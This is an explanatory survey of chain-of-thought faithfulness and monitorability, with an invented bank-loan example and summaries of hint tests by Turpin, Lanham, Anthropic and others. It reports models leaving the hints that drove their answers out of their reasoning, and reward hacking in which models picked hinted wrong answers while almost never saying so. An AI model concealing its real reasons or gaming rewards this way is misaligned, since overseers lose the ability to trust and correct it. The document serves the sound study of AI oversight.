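# Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Language Models: Faithfulness, Debugging Use and Disclosure to Users

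## What a chain of thought is and who can read it

A chain of thought (CoT) is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its final answer. Prompting a model to think out loud makes it more capable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) credits this finding to work from 2021 and 2022. Since 2024, developers have also trained "reasoning models" to write such text at length without being prompted to. Several developers hide this text from users but read it themselves to look for faults and misbehaviour. This raises the questions of whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer and who gets to read it.

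### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. Common words are usually one token and rare words several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary being next. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller probabilities to "your" and "that". Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again, which now assigns 0.77 to "the". This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

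Each run of the model, from the text so far to the probabilities for one next token, is a forward pass. Nearly all frontier systems use a network design called the transformer, and *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) sets out what happens inside it during a pass:

1. The model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
2. The vectors go through $L$ blocks in turn. In every block an attention layer lets each position draw on itself and on earlier positions, and a feed-forward layer then transforms each position on its own.
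3. An output layer turns the vector at the last position into the probabilities $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) calls the number $L$ the model's depth. It is the same however long or difficult the text is, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. The model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results, which then become part of its input. To compute 17 × 24, for example, it can write "17 × 20 = 340", then "17 × 4 = 68", and then add the two numbers.

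In a model with 60 blocks, one pass allows at most about 60 dependent steps. If the model first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can write a result as a token and feed it back through the blocks each time, which allows roughly 60,000 dependent steps. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory and argue that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through it.

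Not everything passes through the chain of thought. Attention also lets a later pass use the vectors from earlier positions, which nobody can read as English. But a later pass can't carry a result from a high block back down to a low one without writing a token. The model can therefore do a good deal of computation between two written words, and the amount depends on its design. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its vectors through the same blocks several times per pass. Such a model can do more serial work before it has to write a token.

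### How developers train reasoning models

A model first learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts are scored and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the company's confidence in this approach to mid-2023, when a project called RLSlow gave the first results suggesting that training models to form their own chains of thought would scale.

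Scoring is the part of training that matters for the written reasoning. Older chatbot training relied on people's preferences between responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many reasoning tasks can be scored more cheaply and less subjectively, because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution. It gives this as one reason reinforcement learning became central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

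*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) denotes a model's output for a question $x$ as $o = (z, y)$, where $z$ is the reasoning trace and $y$ is the final answer. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a verifier sets the reward by comparing $y$ with the correct answer $y^*$, without evaluating $z$. Training therefore reinforces whatever trace came before a correct answer.

A model might make three attempts at 17 × 24. The first has the correct steps and ends in 408. The second also ends in 408, but only because its two errors, "17 × 20 = 350" and "17 × 4 = 58", cancel out. The third has the correct steps but miscopies the total as 480. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the first two attempts receive the same reward and the third receives none.

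*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compared training methods on four open reasoning models and found that rewarding only the final answer raised accuracy but substantially degraded the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, final answers improved as the arithmetic in the intermediate steps got worse. Rewarding both the answer and the steps that a program could check kept the accuracy and repaired much of the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion. The size of the effect in the biggest commercial models is harder to know because their developers don't publish the training in comparable detail.

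Developers mostly reward the result, but sometimes they also reward a trace for being short, using valid steps or keeping to a certain style, which researchers call process supervision. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, restates the company's commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out because the same network writes both the trace and the answer, so training that makes answers look good may change the traces too.

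If nobody grades a model's reasoning trace, training shapes it only through its contribution to a good final answer. Korbak and colleagues compare it in this respect to the model's internal activations. The trace can be sloppy as a result, but safety researchers value it because it may contain material that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, including signs of an intent to misbehave.

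### Three texts from one question

A model outputs its reasoning and its answer as a single stream of tokens. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) shows this with gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has released publicly. The model has learned to emit a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, then its reasoning, then another marker that opens the "final" channel. Ordinary software detects the markers and sends the text in each channel to a different place. Only the markers distinguish the two kinds of text, and if a model mixes up the channels, its reasoning can leak into the answer.

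The model outputs its chain of thought through the analysis channel and its answer through the final channel. The chain of thought exactly as the model wrote it is called the raw trace. Many services show users a reasoning summary instead, a shorter text that usually comes from a second model.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company's guide for programmers, includes a sample response in which 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. The customer pays for all of them and can read at most 162. Another sample shows a request for the capital of France and a summary of the model's reasoning. The summary is several times longer than the six-word answer and describes a plan to add a hint of the city's charm while staying brief.

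The three texts also play different roles in the computation. The model generates every token of the answer with the raw trace in its context, so changing the trace can change the answer. Rewriting the summary shown to the user, even completely, would not change the answer. A summary can accurately condense a misleading trace or misrepresent a good one, so checking the trace is not enough to check the summary.

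### Five readers and a loan

In this invented example, a bank builds a loan assistant on a model that another company developed and hosts. A loan officer enters an application. The model's raw trace reads: "Net income 1,900 a month. Repayments would be 640, about a third of income. Income too low for this loan. Decline." The model's answer is a decision to refuse the loan and a draft letter, which the bank posts. The applicant reads that the bank can't offer the loan because the application did not meet its lending criteria.

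| Reader | In the example | What they can read |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Engineers at the company that trained the model | Raw trace, summary and answer |
| The company building on the model | The bank | The answer, and a summary if it requests one |
| The user | The loan officer | The answer, and a summary if the bank displays it |
| The affected person | The applicant | The letter |
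| The outside auditor | A public body that examines the model | Whatever the developer or the bank hands over |

The developer's position in the table matches current practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company monitors full trajectories, including chains of thought, when it develops and uses the model internally. People do only a little of this reading. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one frontier AI system typically reviews the actions and reasoning text of another.

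Whether the bank can read the raw trace depends on the model it picked. If it had run gpt-oss on its own machines, it would have the trace, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to process it. The guide also notes that OpenAI's hosted models don't provide the raw trace. A customer of the hosted service can end up storing the reasoning in encrypted form and sending it back with each new request, without ever being able to read it.

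In a chat application, the user and the affected person are often the same. Here the user is the loan officer, who can ask the assistant a follow-up question or overrule it. The affected person is the applicant, who never typed anything into the system and may not know that it exists.

Some models have outside auditors. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) draws on that testing to report that many of the properties that let an overseer catch misbehaviour are weakening. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers report to the AI Office on how readable their models' reasoning is. Receiving such a report does not mean the office has read any of the reasoning itself,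 such as the trace behind a particular refused loan.

### Whether the trace is true, and who sees it

Suppose the applicant's income decided the outcome, so the model would have approved the loan if the file had shown 2,600 a month. Now suppose the applicant's postcode decided it, so the model would have refused the loan at any income. The trace cites income in both cases, and the trace and the letter are word for word the same. An engineer cannot tell the two cases apart by reading the trace alone. They differ in faithfulness, which is a relation between the trace and the computation that produced the answer.

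Whether a trace is withheld depends on who is allowed to read it. If the bank sent the raw trace to the applicant, the words and the computation behind them would stay the same. Withholding or disclosing a trace therefore doesn't affect whether it is true.

Disclosing the trace can help or mislead the applicant, depending on whether it is faithful. If her income decided the case, as the trace says, she could ask for a smaller loan or notice that the bank has her salary wrong. If her postcode decided it, the trace gives her a convincing but mistaken explanation, and she might spend a year raising her income for nothing. Anthropic found a similar problem in April 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning users could read. That reasoning often omitted hints the model had used to reach its answer.

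Letting users read a model's chain of thought can affect how developers train the model. Korbak and colleagues consider the proposal that developers make chains of thought visible so that users can report problems. They warn that this could backfire, because developers would then have legal and reputational reasons to train models to produce traces that "look safe".

In the loan case, applicants might start to receive traces, notice that some mention postcodes, and complain. The developer might then penalise any trace that mentions one. If the penalty removes the mention but leaves the postcode's influence on the decision, the next version of the model refuses the same people while citing income, and both the applicants and the developer's engineers lose the evidence of that influence. The penalty might instead remove the influence. Korbak and colleagues allow that supervising the reasoning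 could make models reason more safely, and they call for more research on the trade-off.

Hiding the trace from applicants removes one motive for such a penalty but doesn't prevent one. A developer can hide all its traces and still train on them, for instance by rewarding short ones to save money, and the applicant could not tell from her letter. Korbak and colleagues do not recommend for or against showing users the chain of thought.

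## What it means for written reasoning to be faithful

A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the trace is to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but does not match how the model reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

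A person reading the trace could not tell whether income or postcode decided the loan case. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this problem is general, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. People who rate traces for quality are therefore measuring plausibility. Checking explanations against correct answers doesn't measure faithfulness either, because a faithful account of a mistake should contain the mistake.

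### Legibility, completeness and monitorability

Legibility is how well a reader can understand the text of a trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades it from 0 to 4. A trace in a different language from the user's question scores 0. A trace can score 4 even if its argument is confused and mistaken, as long as a person can follow it.

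Completeness is the degree to which a trace includes everything that contributed materially to the answer. Emmons and colleagues measure a similar property called coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same answer. Coverage is easier to achieve. In the loan example, a reader could conclude from the applicant's low income that the loan should be refused, so a trace that gives only that argument can have full coverage even if the model refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode.

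Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes this testable by requiring a given type of monitor to detect the behaviour in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline. The result depends on the monitor as well as the trace, so a better monitor can raise monitorability without any change to the model.

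The invented traces below show how each property can come apart from faithfulness in the loan example.

| Property | Trace has the property but is unfaithful | Trace is faithful but lacks the property |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | "Income too low. Decline." The postcode decided. | "Surname begins with Z. Decline." The surname did decide, but a loan officer would take this for a glitch. |
| Legibility | "Two missed payments last year. Decline." The English is clear, but the model ignored the payments and used the postcode. | "inc 1.9 rp .64 >.33 D." Income decided, but nobody at the bank can read the shorthand. |
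| Completeness | "Low income counts against her and her postcode counts for her. Decline." Both factors mattered, but the postcode counted against her. | "Income too low. Decline." Income decided, but her short time in her job also counted slightly. |
| Monitorability | "Postcode is on the high-default list. Income too low. Decline." The postcode alone decided, and a monitor that searches for postcodes flags the trace anyway. | "Segment 14. Decline." This is the bank's code for her neighbourhood, which did decide, but the monitor has no list of the codes. |

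### Three definitions that researchers can test

Nobody can yet read a large model's whole computation and compare it with the trace. Researchers instead test for a property that a faithful trace should have, but they disagree about which property that is. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, write $p$ for the prompt, $c$ for the trace and $a$ for the answer. We also write $A(p, c)$ for the answer that results from $p$ and $c$, and $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

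The causal definition requires the answer to depend on the trace. A researcher replaces $c$ with an altered version $\tilde{c}$ and checks whether the answer changes:

$$F_{\text{causal}} = \mathbf{1}[A(p, \tilde{c}) \neq A(p, c)]$$

One drastic version, which Zaman and Srivastava (2025) use in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replaces the entire trace with three dots.

The counterfactual definition requires the trace to predict what the model would do with a different prompt. If a trace gives income as the reason for a refusal, a higher income should change the answer. Pres and colleagues construct a changed prompt $p'$ by altering the factors that the trace presented as decisive, and obtain a new answer $a'$. Their score is

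$$\phi = \mathbf{1}[a \text{ and } a' \text{ both match what } c \text{ implies}] - 1,$$

which is 0 for a faithful trace and −1 otherwise. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, give the job of prediction to a second model, the simulator $g$:

$$F_{\text{sim}} = \mathbf{1}[g(p, c, a, p') = a']$$

They also run the simulator without the trace, because some predictions are easy to make without it. Anyone could guess that an applicant whom the model refused would also be refused with half the income. A trace is "actively helpful" if the simulator is right only with it, and "actively harmful" if the simulator is right only without it.

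The disclosure definition requires the trace to mention what moved the answer. In a hint test, researchers add a cue $h$ to the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and keep only the cases where the answer switches to the one the cue suggests. They then check the new trace $c_h$:

$$F_{\text{disclosure}} = \mathbf{1}[c_h \text{ mentions } h]$$

The average of this score over those cases is the acknowledgement rate.

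A trace can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose someone adds a note to the loan file that reads "Branch manager expects a refusal". The model approves the loan without the note, but when the note is there it writes several lines about low income and refuses. If a researcher replaces those lines with dots, the model approves again, so the trace passes the causal test. It fails the disclosure test because it never mentions the note. It also fails the counterfactual test, because a simulator that reads about low income will predict a refusal for the same file without the note, and the model approves that file.

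Suppose the trace reads "The manager expects a refusal, so refuse", but the note is so easy to follow that the model would refuse even if dots replaced the trace. This trace passes the disclosure and counterfactual tests but fails the causal one.

Zaman and Srivastava separate the influence that a hint has directly from the influence it has through the trace. Let $P(p, c)$ be the probability of the answer that the hint suggests, and let $p_h$ be the prompt with the hint added. Averaged over many questions, the two effects are

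$$\text{direct} = P(p_h, c) - P(p, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = P(p, c_h) - P(p, c).$$

In the loan case, the model might refuse 20% of the time with neither change, 35% if the researcher adds only the manager's note, and 75% if the researcher swaps in only the trace that the model wrote after seeing the note. The direct effect is then 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 55. Most of the note's influence passes through a trace that never mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects of this kind in several open models, and they argue that many traces that fail hint tests are incomplete rather than unfaithful. The lines about income help produce the refusal, but a loan officer who reads them learns nothing about the manager's note.

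### Report, working memory or meaningless tokens

These definitions partly reflect different ideas of what a trace is. The most familiar is that a trace is a report on the model's reasoning. An engineer who accepts this reads the trace like an error log, finds the line that went wrong, and fixes what it describes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could fail. A self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, and the trace reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe the trace will look for a failure to detect the cyclist, but the fault is in the classification.

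When training rewards only final answers, there is little reason to expect the written reasoning to be an accurate report of how the model reached them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) attributes a more general point to the researcher Šekrst, that people read text a model learned to produce alongside a process as a report on that process, although the training never justified reading it that way.

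Another view, shared by Korbak and colleagues, treats the trace as working memory. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. They would write down whatever helped them continue, leave out the mental arithmetic in between, and perhaps use abbreviations that only they understood. The comparison still holds even though a model keeps vectors from earlier positions, because it could recompute all of them from the tokens.

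They illustrate the difference between a memory and an explanation with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from the earlier ones by the rule

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\, C_{n-1-i}.$$

A program that writes the sequence one number at a time needs the first five numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14) to compute the sixth, 42, as 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14. But its output doesn't show the multiplications or additions, and someone who didn't know the rule could only guess at it. The written numbers don't even need their usual meaning. A program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, which would work just as well for the program but mislead anyone else.

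A debugger who takes this view can treat an intermediate result as something the model may have used, then edit it and rerun the model from that point. A factor's absence from the trace is only weak evidence that it played no part. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. METR expects traces to be most informative when the model needs to write something down to do the task. A trace of a long calculation therefore deserves more trust than a few lines before an easy verdict.

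Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, reject both of these readings. They prefer the term "intermediate tokens" and argue that the tokens have no meaning a user can rely on. Some of their evidence comes from small models that they trained on mazes together with the search steps of a standard path-finding algorithm. Training on search steps from the wrong mazes left the models about as good at finding paths, or better. They suggest that intermediate tokens may work as a learned addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, some string $PA$ makes a correct solution more likely:

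$$\Pr[\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T + PA] > \Pr[\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T]$$

This condition does not require $PA$ to make sense to a person. A debugger who agrees would stop reading traces for their meaning and check the solution with an independent verifier. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) also think it unwise to rely on the tokens for safety monitoring in critical settings until there is better evidence that they correspond to internal computation.

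The maze experiments show that a trace can help a model without meaning anything, but they don't show that this is usual in models first trained on a large amount of human writing. Levy and colleagues suggest that such training may make models more likely to use words with their ordinary meanings. Kambhampati and colleagues allow that some passages may read as real reasoning, but they consider this accidental and expect it to fade with more training on outcomes. For now, the working-memory view seems the most useful for debugging, because it lets someone take the ordinary reading of a line as a hypothesis and gives them a way to test it.

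### Why a trace is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues define an explanation as an account of why and how the model produced a particular output. They ask four things of a trace before it counts as a faithful one:

- Each step makes a difference to the conclusion.
- The conclusion depends on the stated reasoning and not on some other cause.
- The trace includes every critical cause.
- The steps follow the appropriate standards of correct reasoning.

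Their example is a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model correctly works out that the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt includes a false hint that the three sides add up to 32, the model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The earlier steps are still true, but they aren't why the model answered 32.

Barez and colleagues call their four requirements for faithfulness jointly necessary, but they also write that one of them, correct reasoning, is not strict because a model can itself reason incorrectly. The second position is easier to defend. If a model refuses a loan because it got a percentage wrong, a faithful trace should contain the wrong percentage.

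They also give a structural reason to doubt that a trace is faithful. A transformer processes information in many components at once, while a trace is a single sequence of text. To divide 24 by 3, a model might recall the answer, recognise 24 from the multiplication table for 8, and compute the division, all at the same time. A trace that describes long division covers at most one of these routes. If several routes lead to the same answer, deleting the written one from the trace may not change the answer.

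Barez and colleagues support using traces for communication and monitoring, but object to treating them as explanations without separate evidence. They also argue that this mistake is common. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and 217 of these based a method or a safety claim on the assumption that the trace reflects the model's computation. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did.

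### How high the bar should be

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that critics often expect too much of written reasoning. Any substantial decision can depend on a huge number of factors. People aren't aware of everything that influences their own decisions, and would need far too many words to list it all. We accept human explanations that leave things out, so it's not clear why we should reject a model's trace for the same reason.

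Jacovi and Goldberg reached a related conclusion before reasoning models existed. They argue that an explanation approximates a process and therefore loses information, so a determined critic can always find a case where the two differ. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and kinds of input. METR similarly distinguishes strict from relaxed faithfulness. In one of its toy examples, the prompt contains the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that in a dream it had to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace fails the strict standard because it hides the clue, but it meets the relaxed standard because it shows every major step from the clue to the answer.

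Leaving out a decisive factor is different from leaving out a minor one. Barez and colleagues don't require a trace to report every internal computation, only the causally important ones. Hint tests count only cases in which the cue changed the answer, so the missing factor is never trivial. The loan applicant loses little if the trace omits a slight concern about her short time in her job, but if it omits the postcode that turned an approval into a refusal, she doesn't learn why she was refused.

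This reply needs refinement because many factors are decisive in the sense that changing them would change the answer, including the size of the loan and the instruction to apply the bank's criteria. Nobody expects a trace to list them all, since readers already take them for granted. Omitting the postcode is worse because it leads the applicant to predict, wrongly, that a higher income would get her the loan. The counterfactual definition captures this difference, but its result depends on which changes a tester tries. A trace might be faithful about income and loan size but unfaithful about postcodes, so a bank would have to decide which factors are important enough to test. Whether an omission counts as "unfaithful" or, in Zaman and Srivastava's terms, "incomplete" makes little practical difference to an applicant who needed to know about the omitted factor.

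### Three hard cases

Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which models solved more problems after producing text with no content (rows of dots or special "pause" tokens). If deleting the dots changes the answer, the dots pass the causal test, although a reader learns nothing from them. They would not help a simulator predict anything, and filler text scores 0 on Emmons and colleagues' coverage scale. The causal test can therefore show that a model uses a trace without showing that the trace means what it appears to mean. Nostalgebraist adds that models need special training to benefit from dots, and that dots help less than real text because they can't carry a result from one step to the next.

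A correct derivation can also come after the model's answer is in effect fixed. Suppose a model can give the square root of 144 without working it out, but writes out a method before answering 12. If a researcher corrupts the method, the model still answers 12, so the trace fails the causal test. Nostalgebraist thinks such failures prove less than they seem to, and imagines a machine that controls a person's voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine then makes them say "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is" and releases control, leaving them to finish the sentence. If they say "French", they contradict what the machine made them say, and the test would count this as unfaithful.

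Despite the failed test, the model may have used the method internally to find the square root before writing it down, which would make the trace accurate. It may instead have recalled 12 and added a textbook method. Changing the number to 169 may not show which happened, because both calculation and recall can give 13, so finding out may require looking inside the model. A student can use the derivation to check the answer in either case, but a debugger trying to predict where the model will fail needs to know how it got the answer, because a model that relies on recall may fail on unfamiliar numbers.

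In the third case, a loan officer refuses everyone from a certain district, whatever their income, and sincerely believes that she is judging them on income. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson to support the point that the reasons people give after a decision may reveal little about how they made it. The officer's explanation fails the disclosure and counterfactual tests, but she isn't lying. Similarly, an unfaithful trace isn't in itself evidence that a model is trying to deceive anyone.

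Barez and colleagues give three reasons to demand more of models, though this may seem unfair when we tolerate the same thing in people. First, developers often use traces without checking them, whereas in critical fields we can check what people tell us against documents and licences. Second, training can separate a model's words from its thoughts, and people don't normally undergo training that does this. Third, we can inspect a model's activations without the legal and moral limits that protect a person's mind. A higher standard is also more practical for models. The bank can run the same file through the model as often as it likes and change only the postcode, but it can't make the officer forget an application and judge it again with a different postcode.

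## Tests that alter the question or the written reasoning

In most tests of faithfulness, researchers change either the question or the written reasoning, then check whether the model's answers change as the trace would lead a reader to expect. For example, a bank that suspects its loan model uses postcodes can change the postcode and run the model again, since it can't find out by reading traces.

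### A hint test on 1,000 loan applications

The most common version is the hint test, which adds a cue to the question and, when the cue changes the model's answer, measures how often the reasoning trace mentions the cue. In the bank's version, the cue is a changed postcode.

Suppose the bank runs 1,000 old applications through the model twice. The second time it changes only the postcode, and 120 decisions flip. The bank reads the 120 traces from the second run and finds that 30 of them mention the postcode. The acknowledgement rate is

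$$\frac{30}{120} = 25\%.$$

The acknowledgement rate excludes the other 880 applications, although the postcode may have counted against some of those applicants without changing the decision. The rate also doesn't measure how much the model relies on postcodes. For that, the bank should look at the share of decisions that flipped, which is 12%. A model that flips one decision in 1,000 and never mentions the postcode has an acknowledgement rate of 0%, but probably does less harm than one that flips 400 and mentions the postcode in 360 of them.

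Some decisions would have flipped anyway, because software draws a model's tokens at random. To estimate how many, the bank can run the original files again with nothing changed. If 40 decisions flip, then roughly 40 of the 120 flips were probably due to chance, and the postcode accounts for about 80. A few of the 30 mentions may come from chance flips too. If 4 of the 40 traces from the unchanged files mention the postcode, the corrected rate is

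$$\frac{30 - 4}{120 - 40} = 32.5\%.$$

The correction matters most when the cue is weak. If changing the postcode had flipped only 50 decisions, the corrected rate would be based on about ten cases. For multiple-choice questions with four options, researchers can instead estimate chance from switches to options that nobody suggested. If 20 answers switch to those two options, then about 10 of the switches to the suggested option were probably due to chance as well.

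### The experiments of 2023

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they gave models sample questions whose answers followed a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, shifted toward those the cues suggested, but their written reasoning gave other reasons.

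In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the trace and kept the question unchanged. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and sampled 100 traces per question. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

Their first test, early answering, cuts the trace off after each sentence and asks for an answer straight away. Let $m(f)$ be the share of cases in which the model already gives its eventual answer after a fraction $f$ of the trace. The area over this curve,

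$$\text{AOC} = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - m(f)\bigr)\, df,$$

is 0 if the trace never changes the answer, and grows as the model relies on more of it. It came to 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 0.02 on the easier of two sets of school science questions. On AQuA the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions it did so less than 10% of the time.

The second test inserts a mistake into the trace and lets the model continue from there. One AQuA problem states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two and got 7.2%, which was one of the options. After another model changed the 24% to 20%, the first model computed 6%, which was not an option, and then chose 4.67%, so the trace clearly affected its answer. The task sets ranked in nearly the same order as before,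 with 0.52 for AQuA and 0.07 for the easy science questions.

Two further tests checked for computation that a reader couldn't see. Replacing the trace with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so extra tokens alone didn't explain why reasoning helped. Rewording the trace left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly all the tasks, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, still recommend hint tests to find justifications that a model writes after its answer is settled, edits to the trace for text that only supports hidden computation, and rewording for hidden codes, and no single test catches all three.

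The science result is less alarming than it looks, because the model got 96% of the easy questions right without any trace, which left little for a trace to change. But how much the model relied on its trace was only loosely related to how much the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the model relied on its trace more than on any other set except AQuA, yet reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point, from 42% to 43%.

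Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. They suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might have to choose a less capable model. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes later work that undermines this advice. In that work, reliance on the trace depended on how much computation the task needed and how the model was trained, rather than on the model's size. Models tuned for reasoning relied on their traces more, while large models without that tuning tended to bypass them. The addition experiments by Lanham and colleagues had already pointed this way, since the same model relied on its trace more when it had more numbers to add.

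### Hint tests on reasoning models

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to two reasoning models in April 2025. They used six types of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, a visual pattern, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, a clue about how the grader works, and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. The average acknowledgement rate across the six types was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% and 19% respectively.

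The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The acknowledgement rate was also lower on average for harder questions. This is compatible with models relying more on written reasoning when a task is hard, because a hint makes a hard question easy by letting the model copy the answer instead of working through the chemistry.

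Anthropic then tested whether training could make the model acknowledge more of what influenced its answers. The team rewarded an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for correct answers to difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting that if the model used its reasoning more, it would also write down more of these influences. Acknowledgement at first rose by 63% on one evaluation and 41% on another, relative to its starting level. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and much more training didn't raise it further.

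Another experiment looked at reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. The team rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of traces. For example, if a question asks which of four things increases cancer risk and a hint wrongly points to fish, a model might write a long argument for fish and never mention the hint. An engineer reading that trace would conclude that the model had its medical facts wrong and might try to correct them with better medical data, even though the reward caused the error.

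Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were multiple-choice, its hints were contrived, and its models came from only two developers. It also notes that the tasks were easy enough to do without written reasoning, and that leaving reasoning out of the trace may be harder for a model that needs the trace to succeed.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint, with every hint pointing to a wrong answer. A text hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. For example, QwQ and OLMo-3.1-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

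DeepSeek R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. So neither number is a fixed property of R1. The overall figure also depends on the mix of hints, since types that change more answers carry more weight. Giving the five text hints equal weight would lower it from 69.7% to about 63%.

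Scoring the same cases in two ways shows how much the judge matters. One method searched for keywords such as "professor said" and passed only the unclear traces to a panel of three language models. The other asked a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

| Hint | Keywords, then a panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
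| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Answer in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Clue about the grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answers | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The hint that gives a professor's opinion has the highest acknowledgement rate under one method and the second lowest under the other. Nearly all the traces for this hint named the professor, but in almost half of them Claude Sonnet 4 did not find that the reasoning depended on the professor's view. Anyone quoting an acknowledgement rate should therefore say who or what judged the traces.

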